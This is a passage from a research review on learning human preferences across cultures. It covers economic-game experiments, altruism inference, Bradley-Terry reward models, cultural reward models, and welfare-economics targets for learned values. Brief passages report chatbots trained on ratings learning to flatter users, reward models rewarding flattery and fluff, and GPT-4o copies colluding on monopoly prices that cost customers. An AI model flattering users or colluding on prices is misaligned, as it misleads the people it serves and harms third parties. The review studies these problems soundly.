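The difference between the groups was statistically significant only in the first round. The gap may not have closed by the third, because Latino participants still tended to share more, and the help that half the participants had just received made a difference harder to detect. But one round with a helpful partner had about as large an effect as group membership, so it is doubtful that the first round measured a lasting cultural value.

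### From onions to donations

The researchers also tested whether the learned values carried over to a different task, in which an agent and a poorer player each have some money and pay expenses at every step. The agent can keep its money or donate one unit. On average, the agent earns 1.25 units per step and spends 1.2, so it barely breaks even. The other player earns 0.25 and has the same expenses.

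To apply the old reward functions, the researchers matched the features of the two tasks by hand. "Other chef has an onion" became "other player has money", and "onions in my pot" became "I have money". Having money oneself had a weight of 1 in both reward functions. The other player having money had a weight of 0.27 in the Latino function and 0.08 in the White one. The Latino weight is 3.4 times the White one, but Latino participants had shared only 1.7 times as many onions per soup, so the weights alone could exaggerate the difference in the groups' behaviour. Both agents also lost a point whenever their own money ran out.

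The Latino-trained agent donated more often, as one would expect if it differs from the other agent only in placing more weight on the other player having money. The test shows that a reward function can transfer once somebody has decided which features correspond, but Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that matching features by hand can introduce bias. Only agents played the donation game, and the researchers propose testing people next. There is reason to doubt that people would behave as the agents did. Among the Orma, for example, wealth predicted contributions to a public good but not ultimatum offers.

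### Watching people with different partners

All participants in the cooking game faced similar partners in the first round, so it is hard to tell people who cared about the partner from people who liked the act of sharing. The learned reward functions do not separate these motives either, because the one for Latino participants gave more weight both to the other chef having an onion and to an onion lying on the bridge.

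Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose separating the two by observing people in different groups. For two people, their model is

total reward = own reward + λ · partner's own reward

The altruism level λ is 0 for a selfish person, 1 for someone who values the partner's reward as much as their own, and negative for someone who wants the partner to do badly. In larger groups, λ applies to the average of the other members' rewards.

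Suppose Ana makes one pot of coffee or tea for herself and a partner. Coffee is worth two points more than tea to Ben and two points less than tea to Chloe. Ana makes coffee 88 per cent of the time when she works with Ben and half the time when she works with Chloe. With β = 1, this gives two equations:

Ana's own liking for coffee + 2λ = 2

Ana's own liking for coffee − 2λ = 0

The solution is a liking of 1 and an altruism level of 0.5. An algorithm that observed her only with Ben would have just the first equation. A selfish coffee lover (liking 2, altruism 0) and an altruist with no preference of her own (liking 0, altruism 1) would fit that equation equally well.

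Ben's and Chloe's tastes are also unknown in practice, so the algorithm must observe them with different partners too. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that it can then determine everyone's λ exactly, and everyone's own reward function up to a constant. The proof requires that a person's partners behave differently enough to change the consequences of that person's actions. It also assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, know each other's tastes, and correctly anticipate each other's behavior.

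Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the idea on simulated players. In one test, three chefs, all selfish or slightly hostile, worked in pairs in a kitchen. The researchers scaled the errors so that random guessing scored 1. With the same amount of data, their main method had an altruism error of 0.076 when the data came from a single pair and 0.008 when it came from all three. The error in the chefs' own rewards fell from 0.225 to 0.016. In a set of randomly generated games, regrouping reduced that method's altruism error from 0.352 to 0.024. It reduced a second method's error much less, from 0.059 to 0.040, so the benefit depends partly on the algorithm.

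The researchers then used the inferred rewards to build artificial partners with any chosen level of altruism. Partners built using data from all three pairs helped the remaining chef almost as much as partners given the true rewards. An existing method, given data from only one pair, produced partners that became no more helpful, and sometimes less helpful, as the researchers raised their altruism. The method did not separate what the chefs wanted from how they felt about each other, so a partner meant to be kind pursued the wrong goals for the chef.

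Real people may not fit the model as well as these chefs did, because the model assumes that a person is equally altruistic towards everyone. The participants who shared more after receiving help suggest otherwise. Suppose Ana has no preference between coffee and tea, but Ben has been kind to her and Chloe has not, so her λ is 0.8 towards Ben and 0.2 towards Chloe. If Ben prefers coffee by 2 points and Chloe prefers tea by 2 points, coffee is worth 1.6 points more than tea to Ana when she is with Ben, and 0.4 points less when she is with Chloe. The algorithm fits a single λ, so it estimates that her altruism level is 0.5 and that she prefers coffee by 0.6 points. If she later works with someone who prefers tea by 1 point, a machine acting for her will make coffee, even though she has no preference herself.

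## Reward models trained on people from different cultures

A single altruism level cannot describe how Ana treats both Ben and Chloe. The problem is greater for a chatbot's reward model, which uses one set of scores to represent thousands of people, often without any record of who made which choice. If raters from different cultures want different answers, the scores must favour some raters over others, and the training method determines which.

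### Counting votes instead of adding up utilities

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's inputs, such as the rater's identity. It proves that Bradley-Terry training on pooled choices ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here means an option's average probability of winning a comparison with another option. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally likely to appear.

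With only two options, the Borda count amounts to a majority vote. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A by 1 unit of utility, 40 per cent prefer answer B by 5 units, and everyone always picks their favourite. A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it ln(60/40) = 0.41 points higher. But B gives raters 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units more utility on average.

A better algorithm could not correct this from the same votes. If the 60 per cent preferred A by 5 units and the 40 per cent preferred B by 1, the votes would be the same, but A would be better by 2.6 units on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility.

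Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to score this information low, which slightly benefits the majority but badly hurts the students who need the grant.

Average utility is not obviously the right goal either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Adding up utilities also requires a common scale for different people, and we can't tell from people's choices that one person's 5 units matter more than another person's 1.

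Random errors can make the votes more informative, because people with weak preferences make more of them. If the raters in the first example follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the 60 per cent who prefer A choose it only 73 per cent of the time, while the 40 per cent who prefer B almost always choose B. A then wins 44 per cent of the comparisons, and the reward model correctly favours B. But in an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), 90 per cent of people slightly prefer an answer that the other 10 per cent find offensive. The offensive answer still wins 56 per cent of the comparisons, although its average utility is lower.

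A reward model can at least flag answers that divide people. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They used data in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. A standard reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its estimated range, that figure fell to 13 per cent for the better of their two versions. The same approach might flag answers that divide cultures, but it wouldn't show which culture objected.

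### How the choice of pairs affects the scores

The ranking also depends on which answers the developers include. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives a second example, with two groups of equal size. One group values answers X and Y at 6 and 1, and the other values them at 3 and 9. Y has the higher average and wins slightly more than half of the comparisons. If the developers add a third answer that everyone values at 2, X beats it 86 per cent of the time and Y only 63 per cent. X then overtakes Y in the ranking, even though both groups still value X and Y as they did before.

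Developers also rarely compare all pairs equally often. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no set of scores fits the data, training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the observed percentages, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often.

Suppose three groups of equal size rank three answers in the orders X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. Two thirds of people then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. If the data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best-fitting reward model gives every answer the same score. If the data contain no comparisons between X and Z, the best-fitting model scores X 0.69 points above Y and Y 0.69 points above Z, which fits the data perfectly. That model predicts that 80 per cent of people prefer X to Z, when only a third do,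 and the developers cannot detect the mistake from their data.

Uneven sampling can also make the ranking differ from the Borda count. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew pairs unevenly in a simulated robot task, and the resulting ranking differed from the Borda count in 107 of 153 situations. A program made these comparisons, so the result does not show how often this happens with human raters.

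### Finding out why raters disagree

Anonymous comparisons may not contain enough information for developers to divide raters into types and train a reward model for each. If half the raters rank three answers X-Y-Z and the other half rank them Z-Y-X, raters split 50–50 on every pair. They would also split 50–50 if all six possible orders were equally common, so the comparisons cannot distinguish two opposed camps from a population without camps.

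Full rankings would distinguish the two populations, because nobody in the divided population puts Y first, while a third of people in the other do. Raheja and Pochhi report a general result that identifying rater types requires rankings of at least three answers. Several comparisons from the same person can also work if the data record who made them. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), the problem also affects methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

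A 50–50 split on one pair of answers has several possible explanations. If half the raters firmly prefer each answer, developers might train separate models. If all the raters are choosing carelessly, developers might average out the noise. If the raters consider the answers equally good and pick one only because they have to, developers might ask a better question.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that two additions to the data can separate these explanations. One is to ask the same rater twice. If two different raters disagree 50 per cent of the time, but the same rater changes their answer only 10 per cent of the time, the 40-point gap comes from lasting differences between people. The other is to let raters abstain, which reveals the ties. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on artificial data. With real raters, the first method would overestimate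 lasting disagreement if people remembered their first answer and repeated it.

Neither addition measures how strong a preference is, but response times might. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that choices and response times together can reveal a population's average preference. The proof assumes that people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold, so they decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the first example, the 40 per cent who strongly prefer B should answer sooner than the others. But the proof also assumes that everyone has the same threshold. If raters in one country were more careful than those in another, their slower answers would make their preferences look weaker.

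### Preference data from seven countries

PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, is one source of data on cultural differences. It contains conversations between language models and people in different countries, often on controversial topics. Participants scored the models' answers, and the data include each person's age, gender and country.

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, used PRISM to train separate reward models for Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. They left out the United States and the United Kingdom because they considered opinions there to be the majority view. Before this training, an existing reward model from the OpenAssistant project picked the answer that people in the seven countries preferred 59 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 52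 per cent in Mexico, barely better than chance, to 64 per cent in South Africa.

Ordinary training on each country's own choices raised the average to 62 per cent. With Tülu 3, a newer and larger reward model, the same training raised the average only from 62.6 to 62.9 per cent. If differences between countries were the main reason for the errors, data from the right country should have helped more. Disagreement within countries, careless scoring and small samples could all contribute. Without figures for Americans and Britons, it is also unclear whether the original models predicted their choices any better.

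Oh and colleagues try to make better use of the data in two steps. First, they discard choices that the existing reward model already predicts, so that training concentrates on what is distinctive about a country. Second, they give less weight to choices that strongly contradict the existing model. In the basic version of their formula, a choice has a weight of 0.61 if the existing model scores the chosen answer 0.5 points below the rejected one, and 0.05 if the gap is 3 points.

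With the OpenAssistant model, the tuned version of this method averaged 63.4 per cent, 1.3 points better than ordinary training. The largest gain was in Mexico, where the untuned version scored 67.7 per cent and ordinary training 60.9. With Tülu 3, the full method did worse than ordinary training on average, and weighting alone improved the result by less than 0.2 points.

The researchers also compared the OpenAssistant scores with national answers to opinion surveys. In four countries, the similarity rose from 83 to 90 per cent on average, although it fell slightly in Australia. They chose these countries because the method had worked best there in the first test.

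The data limit what these results show about culture. All the training text was in English, including the conversations from Chile, Mexico and Israel. A country needed only slightly more than 20 participants to qualify, and Oh and colleagues reserved 15 per cent of each country's participants for testing, so a country with 25 participants would have about four people in the test set. The researchers also caution that treating a country as a culture hides minorities within it. In the Global Preference Survey, people within a country differed far more than countries did, which supports this caution.

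The weighting step is more debatable. Oh and colleagues argue that strong disagreements are more likely to be errors, and that giving them less weight prevents a model from becoming too skewed. But a real cultural difference can also produce a strong disagreement. A reward model trained on students would assign a high probability to people accepting six coins out of ten, so this method would give almost no weight to the Au's refusals.

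### Testing what reward models know about cultures

Another approach is to use one reward model that recognizes which answer suits which culture. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this ability that covers ten cultures, each with its own language. In each of the 8,576 questions, the reward model has to pick the one suitable answer out of four, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

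The best model scored 76.5 per cent on average, with 83.4 per cent in German and 69.9 per cent in Arabic. The leading models did well on safety but did worst on questions about values, taken from the World Values Survey.

These scores measure knowledge about cultures more than agreement with their members. Language models wrote all the answers, and the researchers produced the unsuitable ones by giving the models reference material from the wrong culture. Three annotators checked 200 questions for each culture, but nobody asked a sample of people in each place which answer they liked best.

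Zhang and colleagues also altered some of the answers to see what the scores depended on. Weaker models' scores changed more when the researchers rephrased an answer, translated it or removed the name of the culture than when they changed the cultural fact that made it suitable. The strongest models showed the opposite pattern.

### Biases that do not come from raters

A reward model begins as a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did,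 while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher.

Christian and colleagues had earlier found this contrast even between two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. One gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and the other to variations of "Love". Someone who saw only the finished models might have wrongly guessed that one had learned from raters in an individualistic culture and the other from raters in a more communal one.

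Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models in exactly the same way to see whether more preference data would remove the difference between them. With 77,000 preferences, the difference narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. With another data set, roughly 100,000 preferences largely removed it, but reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many preferences. The evidence comes mostly from one-word answers, so it is less clear how much the bias affects the scores of longer answers.

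Reward models also respond to surface features more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or heavier in jargon, while trying to keep everything else the same. They had people and models choose between the versions. The models' choices differed from those of the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. The five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

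Raters' choices may have contributed to this. When only one of two answers in the training data contained a list, raters had chosen the one with the list 65.5 per cent of the time. Lists may have been clearer in those cases, but a reward model can learn to score them higher in general. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the rate of contradictions to 32.5 per cent by adding training examples in which the exaggerated version was the worse answer.

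Habits such as favouring long answers could easily make a reward model look culturally biased. If raters in one country like short answers, the model will disagree with them more often, even on questions where their values match everyone else's. A cultural skew in a reward model therefore need not come from its raters. Raters can also introduce a skew for reasons other than culture. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions may shift people's choices, though they have not yet tested this. To show that raters' culture causes a skew, researchers would have to compare raters from different cultures while keeping the language model, the answers, the working conditions and the training the same.

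### Language models in economic games

Players in the economic experiments divide money, whereas a rater who prefers the more generous-sounding of two answers gives up nothing, and no other player gains or loses. The differences between societies in offers, refusals and punishment therefore don't show how people in those societies would rate a chatbot's answers. To find out whether generous players prefer different answers from less generous ones, researchers would need the same people to do both tasks.

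Researchers can directly measure how a language model plays the games. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by Chen, Hansen and Lu, summarizes experiments that the three published with Amit Dhanda in 2025. They had GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, play ultimatum games, trust games and sequential prisoner's dilemmas, in which the second player sees whether the first has cooperated. The model played both roles in each game, with six sets of payoffs per game, and reported what it expected the other player to do.

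The researchers then fitted a utility function with Fehr and Schmidt's two weights and a third for "Kantian" reasoning, which means choosing what would be best if everyone chose the same. They compared the results with estimates that Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger, who designed the games, had made for people.

| Weight | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of being ahead (δ) | 0.67 | 0.24 |
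| Dislike of being behind (α) | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Kantian reasoning | About 0 | 0.10 |

The difference in δ is large. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a dictator with δ = 0.67 gives away half the money, and one with δ = 0.24 keeps it all. The human figures come from one study, and a different population might have given a different benchmark.

It is also doubtful that GPT-4o was weighing payoffs at all. Chen and colleagues report that its choices hardly changed when the payoffs did, and had little connection to what it expected the other player to do. A player who cooperates out of habit would behave the same way, and fitting a utility function to those choices would still give a value for δ. Other leading models in the study showed similar patterns. The experiments do not show whether this behaviour came from the raters, the original text or some other part of training.

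Telling GPT-4o to be selfish or to reason like a Kantian changed its average behaviour only modestly, but retraining it worked better. The researchers used utility functions to calculate the best choice for various payoffs, then trained the model on a few hundred of these examples with written explanations. One version learned to maximize its own payoff and the other to include Kantian reasoning. When the two versions played the games again, their estimated utility functions were closer to the intended ones, and their choices fitted their own expectations better.

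Some effects carried over to other tasks. The Kantian version's score for resisting attempts to elicit harmful answers rose from 0.22 to 0.84, but it invented facts as often as before. In a simulated market, two copies of a model repeatedly set prices under instructions not to undermine profits. The original GPT-4o's prices rose to the monopoly level and sometimes above it, which benefited its rival but made customers pay more. The selfish version settled at the monopoly price. The Kantian version resisted stable collusion, and its prices moved towards competitive levels when the researchers encouraged it to explore.

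## Whether learned values should copy, correct or replace observed choices

The researchers who retrained GPT-4o had to decide whether it should become selfish or Kantian, and they could not determine this by experiment. The same problem arises for every learned value, because a reward function is biased only relative to some target. Researchers defend three main targets for a machine: the preferences people reveal in their choices, what people would choose if they were informed and made no mistakes, and the standards people would endorse for the machine's role.

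### What choices reveal

Economists have traditionally judged whether people are better off by asking what they would choose. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, sets out the premises: each person is the best judge of their own well-being, has coherent and stable preferences, and chooses according to them. If a policy replaces Norma's sandwich with a salad, an economist can judge whether she is better off from evidence of which she would choose, without a theory of the good life. The reasons for deferring to Norma are that it is her life and that only she knows directly how she feels. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe a version in which choices deserve respect "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else".

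Standard preference learning pursues this target but does not reproduce behaviour exactly. If a player takes revenge on 60 of 100 occasions, an imitator would do so 60 per cent of the time. The Boltzmann formula with β = 1 assigns revenge a reward ln(60/40) = 0.41 higher than doing nothing, and a machine that maximizes this reward takes revenge every time, treating the 40 acts of restraint as mistakes.

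The main objection to copying observed choices is that it preserves mistakes and malice. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know traffic comes from the right. An algorithm that treated this as a revealed preference would infer that they like danger. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, make a similar point about chatbots. People say they want accurate and honest answers, but they give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so a system trained on their ratings learns to flatter them.

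Defenders can reply that nobody else has standing to overrule what a person wants. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics has shown people choosing poor means to their ends, but has never shown that their ends are wrong. An analyst who thinks Norma likes apples too much merely disagrees with her. This argument protects unusual tastes, but it doesn't justify copying the pedestrians' choices. It also defends revenge only weakly, because deferring to people about their own well-being gives them no authority over someone else's. An economist would count the victim's loss separately, whereas a machine that serves only the avenger would ignore it unless the avenger cared about it.

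### What people would choose without mistakes

Bernheim and Rangel keep choices as the guide but discard some of them. They first separate the options from "ancillary conditions", features that may affect a person's choice but that someone choosing on their behalf should ignore. Their test is whether a feature stays the same when somebody else makes the decision. A car's colour does, so it belongs to the option, but the time at which the person decided does not, so it is an ancillary condition.

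The analyst then removes mistakes. In Bernheim's definition, a choice is a mistake if the person misread the options in a way that conflicts with the information they had, and would choose differently without the misreading. Suppose Norma picks a yellow box because she misremembers seeing bananas in it. It actually holds pears, and a red box holds apples. Her choice was a mistake if she would switch to the red box after looking inside both. Otherwise, she was right by luck. This definition avoids the circularity of using true preferences to identify mistakes while removing mistakes to find true preferences.

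Among the remaining choices, one option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. In one experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. If one student had both valuations, the mug would rank above $3 and below $8 but would have no ranking against $5, whereas a reward model would have to give the mug a single score.

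The word "never" is a problem when data are noisy, because a Boltzmann-rational person eventually picks every option, so the rule would rank nothing. An engineer could ignore rare choices, but Bernheim and Rangel warn that people may choose best under a rare condition, for example when somebody presents the information clearly.

### The inner rational agent

Other economists try to reconstruct all of a person's preferences. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein ask what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose a statistical version. In their example, a doctor is choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about treatments. The doctor fits a model to those answers that includes loss aversion and distorted probabilities, removes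 both, and acts on the preferences that remain. Algorithms that infer a person's biases along with the reward function use the same approach.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach assumes each person contains a perfectly rational agent whose wishes the person's psychology distorts. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. If the reasons for fruit are stronger, SuperReasoner takes fruit. But if the reasons don't settle the matter, SuperReasoner can take whatever is at the front, as Joe does, without breaking any rule of logic. SuperReasoner could invent a fixed ranking to be consistent, but that ranking would reveal nothing about what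 Joe wants.

Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. With the mug, however, the two valuations conflict, but nothing shows whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

Bernheim agrees that economists should not assume true preferences exist. People may combine the things they care about only when they have to choose, and may do so differently each time. His framework therefore leaves such conflicts unresolved. *The Econ within or the Econ above* instead defends reconstruction by treating rationality as coherence among a person's attitudes, which requires no inner agent. Sugden stands by the criticism and argues that people's opportunities should take priority over their welfare. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) responds to Sugden and points out limitations of his alternative.

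The criticism is serious for preference learning because a reward function ranks every pair of options. If Joe has no settled preference between cake and fruit, an algorithm will infer one anyway, which will depend on how the cafeteria arranged its counter when the data were collected. Bernheim and Rangel's partial ranking avoids this, but it sometimes gives a machine no basis for choosing between two options.

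### Standards for a role

Tan and colleagues propose that an AI system should aim to meet standards appropriate to its role rather than satisfy preferences, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. Raters who compare chatbot answers already supply evidence about such standards, since they usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it themselves. Tan and colleagues still accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost.

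For general-purpose assistants, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant, which learns what its user wants but doesn't assume that a preference from one setting holds in another. When a choice is hard, it informs the user without pretending to know which option is best. It may refuse to harm others and try to dissuade a user who wants to hurt someone out of anger.

But norms conflict, and someone must decide whose norms count. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive. They propose seeking agreement among the people affected, with different standards for different systems. Copyright holders, for instance, might have a veto over uses of their work that most users would enjoy, so agreement need not mean majority rule. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops the idea by proposing ways to approximate what the affected parties would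 agree to, since a full negotiation before every decision would take too much time and computation.

Kazeev and Phan reply that a negotiation among people with bad values may just endorse those values. They want a fixed minimum beneath any local standards: a system should be as competent as possible while staying accurate, honest and lawful. It would refuse to help with a bribe even where bribery is normal. To answer the charge that this minimum is itself a product of one culture, they base each part of it on something other than people's approval. That works well for accuracy, which can be tested against forecasts. It works less well for lawfulness, which they define by how predictably and impersonally rules are applied, because where people expect officials to favour their friends, whether rules should be impersonal is part of the dispute.

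Other recent work is more sympathetic. *Positive Alignment* (2026) agrees that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) accepts that ratings stand in for norms, but points out that training fixes those norms at the time of data collection while users and the world keep changing. *Reading the Room* (2026) proposes following the norms that a community currently adopts and enforces. In its experiments, however, language models tended to imitate behaviour that wasn't a norm, much as children copy pointless steps in a demonstration. According to *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), researchers frequently fail to define the population whose norms they have in mind.

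### Three choices under three targets

For three choices from the economic experiments, the table lists what a machine acting for the person would do. Its actions depend heavily on whether the learned values copy, correct or replace the observed choice.

| Person's choice | Copy choices | Correct mistakes | Follow the role's standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a generous gift | Refuse | Refuse, unless the person misunderstood the consequences | Respect the custom, or ask |
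| Punishes a high contributor | Punish | Punish, unless the person misunderstood the situation | Dissuade or decline |
| Avoids a favourable gamble | Avoid it | Depends on whether the caution is a taste or a misjudgment | Explain the odds, then follow the person's wishes |

Kazeev and Phan's floor would not settle any of these cases, because none of the choices requires a lie or a crime.

Learned values can support refusing a gift whether they copy, correct or replace observed choices. The Au and the Gnau may have refused offers above half to avoid a debt. If they dislike being in debt, Bernheim would not overrule them. If they understood that the game was anonymous, forgot this when deciding, and would otherwise have accepted, the refusal was a mistake. But these communities have little privacy, so a responder who expected others to find out may have been right. An analyst who calls the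 refusal an error just because six coins are better than none is applying the selfishness axiom and assuming that gifts carry no obligation, which is untrue under Au and Gnau custom.

The targets differ more in how they treat punishment of a high contributor. Correction as Bernheim defines it can leave revenge in place, because he follows the economic convention of not screening out resentment or even sadism, which he considers a moral question outside economists' expertise. Revenge on the wrong person is harder to classify. In the 16-city experiment, a player who wrongly blamed a high contributor for an anonymous punishment and retaliated had not contradicted any available information. Retaliating was therefore not a mistake by Bernheim's definition, but it could be one by Thaler and Sunstein's, because a player with complete information might have spared the contributor.

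A good assistant would probably decline to help a player punish a generous contributor. The strongest reason to decline is the harm to the contributor, which applies even if the punisher made no error. But in cities where players punished generous contributors heavily, a machine that learned norms from what people enforce might infer that generosity was against the rules and should be punished. Researchers would have to ask the players what conduct they approve of, since the punishments alone don't show it.

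Risk aversion shows how a correction can impose one group's taste on another. In the lottery experiment, the median Chilean participant valued a one-in-four chance of ten points at only 0.70 points, while the median Israeli preferred it to one point for certain. The Chilean figure has at least two explanations:

- Ten points may be worth only 2.8 times as much to the person as one point, which gives 0.25 × 2.8 = 0.70.
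- The person may value every point equally but treat a 25 per cent chance as if it were 7 per cent, which gives 0.07 × 10 = 0.70.

A machine that corrects distorted probabilities would keep the Chilean's cautious choice under the first explanation, but under the second it would raise the value to 2.5 points and gamble. Choices at other odds could help distinguish the two explanations, but they could not show that the person would want the correction.

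Even an expert may resist a correction. Infante and colleagues recall that Leonard Savage, who helped to found modern decision theory, broke his own axioms when he first chose a gamble from each of two pairs. He considered the inconsistency intolerable, yet felt drawn to his original choices. His choices conflicted under the axioms, but the axioms didn't determine which one to change. They give even less reason to treat the average Israeli's attitude to risk as correct and the average Chilean's as biased, since each can be consistent with the axioms.

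### "Rational" and "reasonable" people

Correcting people's choices toward greater personal gain would at least apply their own standard if they thought good judgment meant maximizing that gain. In *Folk standards of sound judgment*, Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) tested whether people think this by asking participants, mostly in North America, what "rational" and "reasonable" people would do. In a dictator game with $10, participants expected a reasonable person to share 7 to 20 per cent more than a rational one. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, 303 answers predicted that a reasonable person would cooperate and 84 that they would defect. For a rational person, the split was 190 to 197.

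If one player had cooperated and the other had defected, participants considered it reasonable, though not kind, for the cooperator to defect in the next round. This supports retaliating against someone who has failed to cooperate, but not punishing someone who has contributed generously.

The researchers repeated the dictator question in Pakistan with bank employees, street merchants and villagers who mostly barter. Overall, these participants also expected reasonable people to give more than rational people, and placed their own gifts in between. The difference was clear among the merchants and villagers, but smaller and not statistically significant among the bank employees. More educated participants were less likely to expect extra generosity from a reasonable person. An engineer who consulted only educated people could therefore overestimate how many people accept maximization as the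 standard.

This evidence mostly concerns what people expect, not what they do. Participants also seem to have understood "rational" partly as "selfish", so their answers don't show that they would reject consistency. The answers are a reason not to correct generosity into self-interest, but they don't count against correcting mistakes like that of the pedestrians who look the wrong way.

Grossmann and colleagues also asked which kind of agent should act for each side in games, negotiations and legal disputes. Participants tended to want a rational agent for themselves and a reasonable one for the other party. If everyone got the agent they wanted for themselves, rational agents would face each other. If agents in the prisoner's dilemma decided independently and behaved as participants expected, two rational agents would both cooperate 24 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for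 two reasonable ones. People choosing separately could therefore end up with a kind of agent they would reject if they had to agree on one for everybody.
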